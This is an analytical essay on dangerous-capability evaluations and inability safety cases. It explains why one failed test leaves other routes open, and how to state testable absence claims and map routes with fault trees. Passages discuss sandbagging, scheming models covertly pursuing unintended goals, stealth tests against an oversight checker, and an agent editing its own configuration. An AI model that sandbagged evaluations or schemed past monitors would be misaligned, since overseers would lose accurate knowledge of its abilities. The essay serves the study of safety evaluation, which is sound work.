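# Does closing one route to a dangerous capability show that the capability is absent?

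## Why one failed route does not show that a capability is absent

AI developers test their models for hazardous abilities before release, and when a model fails a test, they sometimes conclude that it lacks the ability. One failed test rarely supports that conclusion, because a model has a capability if at least one way of using it to do the task works. A model that cannot answer a question from memory may answer it with access to a textbook or after a week of extra training. Each of these ways is a *route*, a particular combination of what the model, its tools and its user contribute. The capability is absent only if every route fails, and one failed test closes at most the route that the evaluator tested.

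Failure on one route is evidence that the others would fail too if the failure happened at a step that every route requires, or if the test was at least as favourable to success as every other route. Either condition can hold in practice, but a developer who relies on one needs separate evidence that it holds.

### Evaluations, safety cases and inability arguments

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a specific task that could lead to serious harm. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe how evaluators build one. Evaluators start from an unacceptable outcome, work out strategies a person or an AI system could use to bring it about, and then write tasks that track whether the model could carry out those strategies. Testing a hazardous task directly, such as helping to make a weapon, would be unsafe, so evaluators use *proxy tasks*,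 which are harmless or partial tasks whose results stand in for the hazardous one. For the risk that a terrorist could get detailed instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot, *Safety Cases* gives the example of testing whether the model scores above 50% on a set of related questions.

Developers run these tests because release decisions depend on them. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a news article, reports that AI companies had for a couple of years justified releases by arguing that an AI which can't do dangerous things must be safe. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the outlet that the companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores, on the reasoning that a model that does badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. The article warns that models would soon start passing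 the quizzes. A separate problem is that a model that fails them may still have the capability, because answering a quiz from memory is only one of several routes to it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

Test results feed into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Several British industries already use safety cases. For AI, Clymer and colleagues have in mind a case that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment period stays below some threshold, say 0.1%. They sort the arguments that could go into such a case into four kinds, and explain them with a robber and a diamond:

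- An *inability argument*: the robber cannot take the diamond whatever the surroundings, because he is an infant who can't walk yet.
- A *control argument*: he could take it if he were free, but he is in jail.
- A *trustworthiness argument*: he could take it and won't, because he is firmly committed to obeying the law.
- A *deference argument*: a credible security manager vouches for the diamond's safety.

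The relevant argument here is inability. The developer has to show that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and removed every restriction. Clymer and colleagues give the standard form of this argument six premises. First, a *red team* (people who play the attacker) has identified the strategies for causing the harm. Second, a model that fails the team's proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies. Third, the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at them). Fourth, fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. Fifth, the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Sixth, the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people and AI systems it stands in for.

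Only the third premise is a test result. The other five extend that result to untested routes and times, and they are harder to establish. Red teams will inevitably miss some strategies, as *Safety Cases* concedes, and are unlikely to find the best scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan, call tools and act over many steps) for a task. *Safety Cases* therefore proposes a margin of safety, which means showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task, so that a modest improvement in scaffolding would not matter. Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be strong when this margin is large, as with GPT-2, an early language model that could do very little. Whether evaluations can ever set an upper limit on a more capable model's abilities is disputed.

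### The routes

A harmless example is translation from a language with so few speakers and so little published text that none of it was in the model's training data. We consider seven routes to this capability.

| Route | How the task gets done | In the translation example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model answers from what it has learned | It translates from memory |
| Retrieval | A person or a search system puts relevant text in front of the model | It reads dictionary entries and sample sentences first |
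| Tools and scaffolding | Software lets the model search, run programs, keep notes and act over many steps | It queries a digital word list and keeps a table of endings it has worked out |
| Longer runs | The same model gets more reasoning, more attempts or more time | It drafts, checks each word and redrafts |
| Further training | Someone changes the model's weights using new data | A linguist trains it on translated sentences |
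| Other models | Another AI system does part of the work | A small dedicated translation model writes the first draft |
| People | A user supplies knowledge, judgement or physical work | A student of the language picks the best of five candidates |

Recall is a *direct route*, and so is a longer run if the model works unaided. The others are *indirect routes* because something outside the current model supplies part of what the task needs.

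Researchers have run a version of this example with Kalamang, a Papuan language that language models had not seen in training but for which a linguist has written a grammar and a dictionary. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained small models on other languages, rewarding them for good translations made with reference material in the prompt. They then tried the models on Kalamang with the material and without it. Without it, one output for a sentence meaning "Granny Ruslan's grandmother is still strong" was "Nina Ruslan speaks a strong word", which is fluent and wrong. With dictionary entries, sample sentences and grammar passages in the prompt, the output matched the reference translation exactly, and the score for translating into Kalamang roughly doubled. An evaluator who had stopped at the memory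 test would have been right that the model did not know Kalamang and wrong that it could not translate it. (The translations were still well short of what models manage in widely documented languages. An open route is not necessarily a good one.)

It is hard to predict which part of the outside help will improve a model's performance. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the Kalamang grammar book into its translated example sentences and its explanations, and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. The form in which a model is given grammar also matters. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, gave models the same grammar rules in two forms for two other rare languages, Xibe and Chintang. Most of the models translated substantially better when the prompt walked through the particular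 sentence step by step than when it listed the relevant rules. So an evaluator who pasted in a list of rules and saw no gain would have ruled out only that way of presenting grammar, and the model might still translate better if given the same rules in another form.

Further training can also produce much the same capability as retrieval. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences, and it translated into Kalamang about as well as a far larger general model that had the entire book in its prompt.

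Routes can also be combined, and there is little published testing of combinations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chemical and biological evaluations generally assess individual tools, while a complete real project might involve several AI systems. The report leaves open whether such evaluations understate or overstate the risk.

### Some route against every route

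The logic is short enough to write down. Let $R$ be the set of routes open to a given system and user within stated resources, and let $W(r)$ mean that route $r$ gets the task done. Then

$$\text{capability present:}\quad \exists\, r \in R,\; W(r) \qquad\qquad \text{capability absent:}\quad \forall\, r \in R,\; \neg W(r)$$

A single success proves the statement on the left, but a single failure, on route $r_1$, proves only $\neg W(r_1)$, which is one of the claims that the statement on the right requires. This is why Clymer and colleagues consider it easy for developers to show that a dangerous capability is present and much harder to show that it is absent.

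One exception arises when every route in $R$ needs the same step $s$. If the system and its user have no way to get $s$ done, every route is closed. The difficulty is in describing the step correctly. Every route to translating Kalamang needs some source for the meanings of the words, but the model does not have to remember them, because a dictionary can supply them. Even a very poor score on a memory test therefore does not show that the shared step cannot be done.

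In a safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly a working knowledge of its own circumstances. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks either one is enough to rule out the harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines routes to severe harm that don't require such stealth. One example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. This was an accident that involved no concealment, and one could reply that a system with harmful aims would attract more suspicion than a careless engineer. Still, the case shows that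 privileged access and a lapse in ordinary controls can be enough for severe harm, which gives good reason to doubt that every route requires exceptional stealth. Because this objection is to the assumption that stealth is necessary, it would apply even if DeepMind's test results were perfect.

The exception for favourable tests works differently. Let $r_0$ be the tested route, and suppose that whenever any route would succeed, $r_0$ would succeed as well:

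$$\forall\, r \in R,\; W(r) \Rightarrow W(r_0)$$

Then a failure on $r_0$ rules out the rest. If an infant left alone with an unlocked display case cannot take the diamond, he could not take it with guards and alarms in place either. For Kalamang, the model would have to fail even with the dictionary, the sentences, the tools, the extra training, plenty of time and a helpful linguist.

Extra help sometimes makes a model perform worse, so a test that provides more of it is not necessarily more favourable. When Šnajdr and colleagues replaced their reward-based method with ordinary supervised training on other languages, the models did worse than the untrained originals on four of the five unseen languages, even with the reference material in the prompt. An evaluator who tested only that trained version might have thought the conditions were generous when the training had actually made the model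 worse. However much effort goes into a test, evaluators need to compare it with the alternatives before calling it "most favourable".

The comparison also requires knowing what $R$ contains. The external reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the language model or also its scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the *defeaters* of a safety case, the specific reasons to doubt its steps. It leaves open a closely related defeater, which is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add a stealth capability that the tested model lacked.

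### Not knowing, not complying, not trying and not being able

A model's failure on a test may not even show that the tested route is closed. Four conditions can produce the same bad score, and evaluation reports often don't distinguish between them.

When one route fails, the model may *not know*, meaning that the information or skill is missing from what it learned, as with Kalamang. It may *not comply*, meaning that it has the knowledge but refuses, typically because its developer trained it to. It may *not try*, meaning that it produces less than it could without openly refusing. This includes *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, but a badly worded prompt can have the same effect without any intent by the model. Or it may be *unable to do the task by any route*, and the capability is absent only in this last case.

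Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem by distinguishing competence (what a subject could do under ideal conditions) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that people readily doubt that a language model's good score reflects competence, but seldom doubt that a bad score reflects its absence. An animal may fail the mirror test of self-recognition because it has no interest in removing the mark on its body, and a student who cannot solve a problem mentally may solve it with pen and paper. Similarly, some models fail a hard problem when the evaluator allows only a little reasoning, but solve it when allowed more. In a dispute over analogy puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet, one side took the models' poor scores as a sign that they lacked general analogical reasoning. The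 other side replied that the puzzles require counting letter positions, which the models do badly unless they can run code.

An evaluator of hazards can be less concerned than a psychologist about where the ability resides. Millière and Rathkopf see pen and paper as removing an obstacle and revealing something about the student. But a safety decision depends on whether the problem gets solved, so the evaluator can treat the student with pen and paper as another route to the solution.

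*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, uses a rule of inference that applies well here. A model's failure supports the conclusion that it lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. A failed closed-book test, taken alone, is compatible with all four conditions, though the details of the output can narrow them down a little. An explicit refusal shows that the model didn't comply, but leaves open what it knows. A confident wrong answer is unlikely to be a refusal, but it could come from ignorance or poor effort. Neither output is much evidence of how the model would perform if it were given the relevant text.

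Definitions can hide the same gap. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average score, over a range of questions $q$ and prompts $p$, stays above a baseline $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \;\geq\; \tau$$

It divides capabilities that do not show up into *latent* ones, which prompting or steering can bring out, and *absent* ones, which the model would need explicit training to acquire. These terms are useful for studying how models work but poorly suited to safety claims. An average can stay low while one prompt in a hundred succeeds, and one prompt may be all that a determined user needs for a hazardous task. Anybody who has the weights, suitable data and the means to train can also give the model a capability that is "absent" in this sense.

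## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A developer who reports that a model "cannot help with cyberattacks" has not yet made a testable claim. If a tester gets useful help after a month of work with custom software, the developer can reply that the claim never covered that much effort. If another tester gets nothing useful in an afternoon, a critic can reply that an afternoon was too short. Both replies are reasonable because the developer has not specified which routes the claim covers.

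### The six parts of an absence claim

An *absence claim* becomes testable once the developer specifies the system, the actor, the resources, the task and its required success rate, the baseline, and the period. The system, the actor and the resources determine $R$, the set of routes that must all fail. The task and its required success rate determine $W(r)$, what it takes for a route $r$ to work. A claim about how much the model helps also needs a baseline. The period limits how long the developer can treat $R$ as unchanged.

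The same weights can run as a bare chatbot or inside software with a browser, a code interpreter and a long-term memory, and "the model" could mean either system. When a claim doesn't specify the system, readers tend to assume that a chatbot's failure also applies to every agent later built on the same weights. Safety engineers conventionally specify the context, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes their usual definition of a safety case, which shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The form of release also matters, because a developer who publishes the weights can no longer take the model offline if the safety case turns out to be wrong (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, 2024).

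A claim also has to name the actor, because people differ in what they can do with the same output. A beginner may fail with a model's help because he can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, while a specialist could tell them apart. If the claim leaves the actor out, a study of beginners can be mistaken for evidence about specialists. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls for explicit assumptions about the tools, skills and resources that an attack needs and about the level of the attacker, from novices to advanced groups that can sustain a long campaign.

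The clearest evidence that resources matter comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance on this task rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens (small units of text) that the model may process. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten runs at 100 million tokens may therefore succeed with a larger budget, so a result of "0 out of 10" means little unless the evaluator states the budget.

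The same test shows why a claim should state the task and the success rate. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed the whole attack in none of 10 runs, but it got through 16 of the 32 steps on average. That result fits the claim that the model cannot complete the attack unaided, but not the claim that it cannot do a substantial part of it. Someone with the right skills might finish what the model started. Rates also vary between evaluations. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in one report and 6 of 10 in a more recent one.

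Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards should start once a model's completion rate on this test is distinguishable from zero, at a fixed budget and over a number of runs chosen in advance. Their criterion is that the lower end of an exact confidence interval is above zero. One success in the planned runs is enough to meet it, so the number of runs determines how low a completion rate the rule can detect.

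The baseline is what the actor could achieve without the model. If a developer reports "no meaningful help" without stating the baseline, the comparison could be with a search engine or with the AI models already on the market. The choice can change the answer, because ten successive models might each add very little to the one before, while the tenth adds a great deal to what a search engine provides. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to measure how well different kinds of attacker do with internet search alone, though they caution that volunteers in a study may not share a real attacker's motives and constraints.

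The last part of the claim is the period it covers. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* includes the claim that deployment poses no unacceptable risk "within its 1 year lifetime", and a commenter asked whether the developer would withdraw the system after a year or had only limited the analysis to a year. In the second case, people would keep using the system after the safety argument no longer covered it. If a claim states no period, people can still cite a result in November that was correct in March, even though someone has since released better agent software.

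### What published claims leave out

Researchers outside the AI companies often make claims without specifying the system they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other applied fields, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts contained a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, although the researchers had tested particular models. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off. Of the 524 full-text papers on such models, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of the test.

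The papers also tended to test weaker models than the best available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure depends partly on assumed dates, because when a paper gave no test date, they generally assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

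Their made-up example is a study of GPT-4o mini that concludes "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The accurate version would add "reasoning off, no tools, no web search". Each omitted setting may cost only a little performance, but the losses can compound. If nine settings each retained 90% of a model's performance and acted independently, the test would show $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ of it. (Gringras and Salahshoor say that real settings interact, so this is only an illustration.)

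The audit shows that the omission is common enough for a reader to check for it every time. It does not establish that the papers' conclusions were wrong, because nobody reran the studies with stronger models or better settings. A language model did most of the classification, and human coders checked a sample. The percentages also can't be carried over to developers' safety reports, because the audit covered academic papers on clinical diagnosis.

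### The cyber template, step by step

Goemans and colleagues show how a developer might specify most of these parts in order. Their template, an inability argument for cyber risk, starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down until each piece is specific enough for a test result to support it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff co-wrote the template, calls it a proof of concept that covers only some of the arguments in a full safety case.

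The argument begins with *risk models*, each of which combines an actor, a method of attack and a target. In the worked example, the actor is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no security knowledge, who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, the ones that require the least sophisticated abilities, reasoning that a system that can't enable these is unlikely to enable harder ones. That reasoning is questionable when a person uses the system to cause the harm. A system might be useless to the data analyst and still save a professional weeks of work, and a developer who tested only the easiest case would miss this.

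The list of risk models can also omit some routes. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the template recommends working with national cybersecurity authorities. Developers cannot list novel attacks in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release, though Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before monitoring detects it.

The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string in a target system. One set of tasks covers discovering weaknesses and another covers exploiting them, and each has score thresholds that correspond to different levels of attacker. If the system can't lift the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, the developer concludes that this risk model is of no concern. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons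 to doubt this conclusion. Commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly, and separate scores may miss how abilities interact. For instance, neither set of tasks covers the route of a person who connects two partial results.

The evaluator then chooses a *setting*: fully automated tests, automated tests with a human overseer who can step in, or experiments in which people work with the system through a chat interface. Goemans and colleagues include automated tests to cover "indirect paths to harm". A technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model, and the agent might achieve more than the same attacker would by typing questions. Chat experiments alone would leave that route untested. Developers still need tests with people, because automated tests alone would show them little about what a person adds. Under the template, experts judge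 which settings are enough.

The argument ultimately rests on the test results, and a low score supports it only if the evaluators brought out as much of the system's ability as the risk model requires. Goemans and colleagues use the term *prosaic underelicitation* for the ordinary failure to do so, in which evaluators get less out of the system than the attacker in question could foreseeably have done. Limited effort may be enough when that attacker is a poorly resourced beginner, but for a state they expect evaluators to use tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and to keep revising all of them until spurious failures stop and further work brings little gain. Even then, a state might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators have never seen. To allow for this, the template sets the score thresholds conservatively, much like the safety margin that Clymer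 and colleagues propose.

The required effort depends on the attacker, so an evaluator cannot know how hard to try until someone has specified the attacker. The template also assumes without evidence that checking the tasks and their thresholds is enough to validate the proxy, and that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. Both assumptions are claims of completeness, and Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

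### Absolute ability and uplift

The template concerns *uplift*, which is how much better people do with the system than with the resources they would otherwise have. A developer could instead make a claim about *absolute ability*, which is whether the system can do the task at all, regardless of what people could do without it.

Suppose that repairing an old radio takes two steps, finding the fault and soldering in a new part. An amateur finds the fault 10% of the time and then solders correctly 50% of the time, so he repairs 5% of radios. A language model can't solder, so its absolute ability to repair radios is zero. But if its advice raises the amateur's chance of finding the fault to 80%, he repairs 40%. With a good manual instead of the model, he might find the fault 60% of the time and repair 30%, so the model adds only ten percentage points over the manual.

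A model that lacks a capability in the absolute sense may therefore still provide large uplift. A model may also be able to do a whole task but provide little uplift, because its users could already do the task just as well. An evaluator checking an absolute claim should concentrate on routes where the system does the work, through recall, tools, longer runs or further training. For an uplift claim, the evaluator should also consider every route on which a person supplies a missing step. A retrieval route matters less for an uplift claim if the baseline already includes the same documents and the person can use them unaided.

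Uplift can occur without anybody becoming more skilled. Anterola and colleagues model the expected harm from one kind of attack as the number of attempts per year $N$, times the probability of success $P$, times the harm per success $h$. The harm that AI adds is

$$\Delta E[H] = N_{\text{AI}}\,P_{\text{AI}}\,h_{\text{AI}} - N_0\,P_0\,h_0$$

where the subscript 0 marks the baseline. A model that only makes attempts cheaper raises $N$, and the expected harm rises with it. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as bringing an attacker up to the level of a higher tier, so a model that let a novice launch a hundred novice-grade attacks instead of one would provide no uplift in their sense. They list attacks on a larger scale or at a higher frequency among the matters for further research.

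### Which routes the thresholds cover

Many developers have published *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. These thresholds determine what anyone claiming that a capability is absent has to deny. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording of three developers' thresholds in July 2026. The table gives the core of each threshold and the routes its wording appears to cover. A "zero-day" exploit uses a flaw that the defenders don't yet know about.

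| Threshold | Core of the wording | Routes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Any route on which the model helps an attacker; no actor or tools specified |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating them | Mainly automated routes, though "including" leaves room for others |
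| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A "tool-augmented model" develops zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or the model carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Tools and scaffolding; the exploit clause excludes human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, biological | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" in "reference scenarios" | People with the model's help, within the chosen scenarios |
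| OpenAI, biological, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | People with the model's help |
| OpenAI, biological, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or completes the engineering work alone | Experts with the model's help, or the model with its tools |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | People with the model's help |
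| Anthropic, novel weapons | "Significantly help" actors such as expert-backed teams | Skilled people with the model's help |

Anthropic has no row for cyber because it dropped that category from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. An earlier version described an ability to "enhance or automate" sophisticated attacks, which would have covered both human-assisted and automated routes, but Anthropic never set an exact threshold. Anthropic's biological thresholds also cover chemical weapons.

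None of the quoted wordings includes a time limit, a computing budget or a success rate. OpenAI's High threshold for biology has the most definite baseline, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world "without generative AI" as its baseline, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which Anterola and colleagues class as capability-based, have none. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold for cyber but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies applied their own wording correctly.

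Small differences in wording can determine whether a route counts toward a threshold. A model that needs one hint from an expert to finish a zero-day exploit falls outside the exploit clause of OpenAI's Critical threshold if "without human intervention" is read strictly. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that its model Astra met the threshold, restates the condition as what a model can do "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step", which seems to allow an occasional hint. Google DeepMind's "reference scenarios" create a different problem, because its threshold would not cover an uplift route that its analysts left out of the scenarios.

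Broad wording can also make a claim hard to test. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that, read literally, its threshold for novel weapons describes significant help that "many models already" give, and that this reading doesn't match the risks it had in mind. A threshold that nearly every model meets can't distinguish the dangerous ones. The policy then in force also didn't specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed the threshold. It called for a compelling argument that the model did not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams, so whoever writes the argument chooses which routes to consider.

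Any such comparison goes out of date quickly, so an absence claim that refers to a threshold needs to cite the version. Anterola and colleagues quote version 3.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* for the biological thresholds, but version 3.4 (2026) took effect twelve days before they published. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so the wording in the last row of the table may no longer apply. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

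### A vague claim rewritten

"Our model cannot help amateurs attack infrastructure" leaves almost everything unspecified. The version below takes its actor and budget from Goemans and colleagues, but specifies three weeks where they say "several weeks". The dates and percentages are invented for illustration.

> This claim covers the period from 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027 and applies to technically educated people with no security training who each have $1,000 and three weeks. They use version V of the model through its public interface, with web search, code execution and any publicly available agent software. At most 10% of them will reach the median score of cybersecurity apprentices working without AI on task suite T. Among similar people with ordinary internet search and no AI model, 5% reach that score.

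A result can now contradict the claim. If a sufficiently large trial finds that 20% of such people reach the apprentices' score, the developer was wrong and can't object that the participants used an agent. A trial with a dozen people would be too small to distinguish 10% from 5% reliably. The claim also covers agent software that appears after the tests but before the end of April, so the developer has to leave a margin for improvement or test again when better software comes out.

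The rewritten claim is deliberately narrower than the original. It does not cover professionals, and it uses a good score on suite T as a proxy for the ability to attack real infrastructure, a use that needs its own supporting evidence. It also assumes that users can reach the model only through the public interface, so it does not cover someone who steals the weights and trains them further.

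## Mapping the routes and looking for a step they all share

A precise claim that a capability is absent specifies which routes count. The developer still has to find those routes and work out how they relate to each other, because that determines how strongly each failed test supports the claim.

### Alternatives and joint requirements

Safety engineers analyse accidents with *fault trees*, which put the accident at the top and its possible causes below. The causes are joined by OR junctions, where any one branch is enough, and AND junctions, where all the branches are required. A hazardous task can be mapped the same way, with the completed task at the top.

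The translation example needs both types. To translate a sentence into a rare language, a system has to understand the language well enough for that sentence and then write the translation. Suppose there are three ways to get that understanding, and the model saw a little of the language in training, so recall sometimes works. The numbers below are invented, and each is the share of sentences for which the step succeeds.

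- Translate the sentence (AND: needs both steps)
  - Understand the language (OR: any one way is enough)
    - Recall: 0.5
    - Retrieval: 0.6
    - Asking a person: 0.3
  - Write the translation: 0.1

A *minimal cut set* is a smallest set of steps that stops every route when someone blocks them all. "Smallest" means that the set contains nothing superfluous, so unblocking any one of its steps opens a route again. This tree has two minimal cut sets. One contains only the writing step, and the other contains recall, retrieval and the person together. A *shared step* is a minimal cut set with a single member. (In an ordinary fault tree the top event is a breakdown, and a cut set is a set of component failures that causes it. The two usages agree if the top event is "the task fails". Anyone who enters "the task succeeds" into fault-tree software and asks for the cut sets will get a list of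 the routes instead.)

If the three ways of understanding succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-0.5)(1-0.6)(1-0.3)=0.86$$

and the system translates $0.86 \times 0.1 = 0.086$ of the sentences, assuming that the writing step works equally often however the understanding came about. Now suppose that the developer removes everything the model remembers about the language. Understanding falls to $1-(1-0.6)(1-0.3)=0.72$ and overall success to 0.072. The model's score on a memory test has gone from 50% to zero, and the system still does five-sixths of what it did before. If the developer instead leaves recall alone and cuts the writing step from 0.1 to 0.01, overall success falls to 0.0086, a tenth of what it was.

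Independence is a strong assumption here, because a sentence made of common words is likely to be easy by every route. In the most extreme case, retrieval solves every sentence that recall or the person solves. Understanding then succeeds for 0.6 of all sentences and translation for 0.06, with or without recall. The same three scores are also possible if recall solves every sentence on which retrieval fails, and the person solves only sentences that retrieval also solves. The system then translates 0.1 of all sentences with recall and 0.06 without it. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator has to record which sentences each route solved, not just the three separate scores.

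Some limits hold however the routes overlap. If $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the alternatives at an OR junction and $s$ is a step that the whole task requires, then

$$\max_i P(r_i)\;\le\; P(\text{some } r_i \text{ works})\;\le\;\sum_i P(r_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{task})\le P(s)$$

Shared steps are so useful because of the limit on the right. If the writing step succeeds for 1% of sentences, the task succeeds for at most 1%, and nobody has to study the other steps, provided enough test failures support the 1% figure. When there are alternative routes, the developer has to lower the success rate of every one, because the task can still succeed at least as often as the best remaining route.

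The limit applies only if there is no other way to do the step. The one-writer calculation was correct for the tree above, but that tree wrongly gives writing a single branch, since a second model could also write the translation. Suppose the second model succeeds on 0.2 of the sentences, independently of the first. Writing then succeeds for $1-(0.9)(0.8)=0.28$ of them, and the whole task for about 0.24. Cutting the first model's rate to 0.01 now lowers the whole task's success rate only to about 0.18.

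A tree also doesn't show when two steps depend on the same resource. A grammar book may help with both understanding a language and writing in it, but a tree would list the book twice, as if the two uses were unrelated. A *capability graph* shows it once, with an arrow to each step that depends on it. Sentences that the book covers well will tend to succeed at both steps, so multiplying the steps' separate success rates underestimates the overall rate. The product is right only if each rate is measured on the cases that got through the earlier steps.

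Balesni and colleagues' treatment of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend, has this form. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write the risk as

$$P(\text{harm by scheming}) = P(\text{can scheme})\times P(\text{will}\mid\text{can})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{will})$$

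A developer can therefore argue that the model can't scheme, or that it couldn't do unacceptable harm even if it did. Either argument is enough on its own if its factor is close to zero. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning and warn that any numbers put into it would very likely be miscalibrated. The formula covers only harm from scheming, not harm from accidents.

A model can be much weaker at a whole task than at its parts when the task requires every part to succeed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for two sets of cybersecurity challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first set, which tests individual bottleneck tasks. In preliminary results on the second set, which simulates complete attacks with several stages, it solved none of the 13 from start to finish. The AND junctions alone would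 be expected to cause some drop, since a model that gets through each of four stages 60% of the time will finish about 13% of its runs. But Google also made the second set harder and more realistic, which may account for part of the gap. As with the simulated 32-step attack, someone with the right skills might also be able to finish what the model started.

Which steps remain therefore depends on the actor as well as the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares the harmful outcome to a gate that an actor reaches by ladder. A state or a well-equipped laboratory already has many of the rungs, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. Musheno notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. Getting the material is plausibly a step shared by all routes to nuclear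 weapons, and no language model can do it. This blocks every route for an ordinary person but none for a state that already has the material, so a step can be shared by every route without being blocked for the actor the claim is about.

### DeepMind's argument from two necessary abilities

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on two shared steps, stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. Its first premise is that a model needs both to cause severe harm by scheming, and its second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. With $H$ for the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, $S$ for the stealth and $A$ for the awareness, the argument is

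$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

This is valid because a model would need both abilities to cause the harm by any route, so nobody has to list what a scheming model might do. DeepMind's conclusion would also hold if its tests of one ability were worthless, as long as the model really did lack the other.

The tests for the second premise are proxy tasks. In one awareness test, "Max Tokens", the task needs a longer answer than a configuration file lets the agent write at a time, so the agent has to notice the limit and change its own configuration. In a stealth test, a customer support agent can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did moderately well on stealth but never succeeded on 8 of the 11 awareness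 tests in 50 trials. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests, according to Google.

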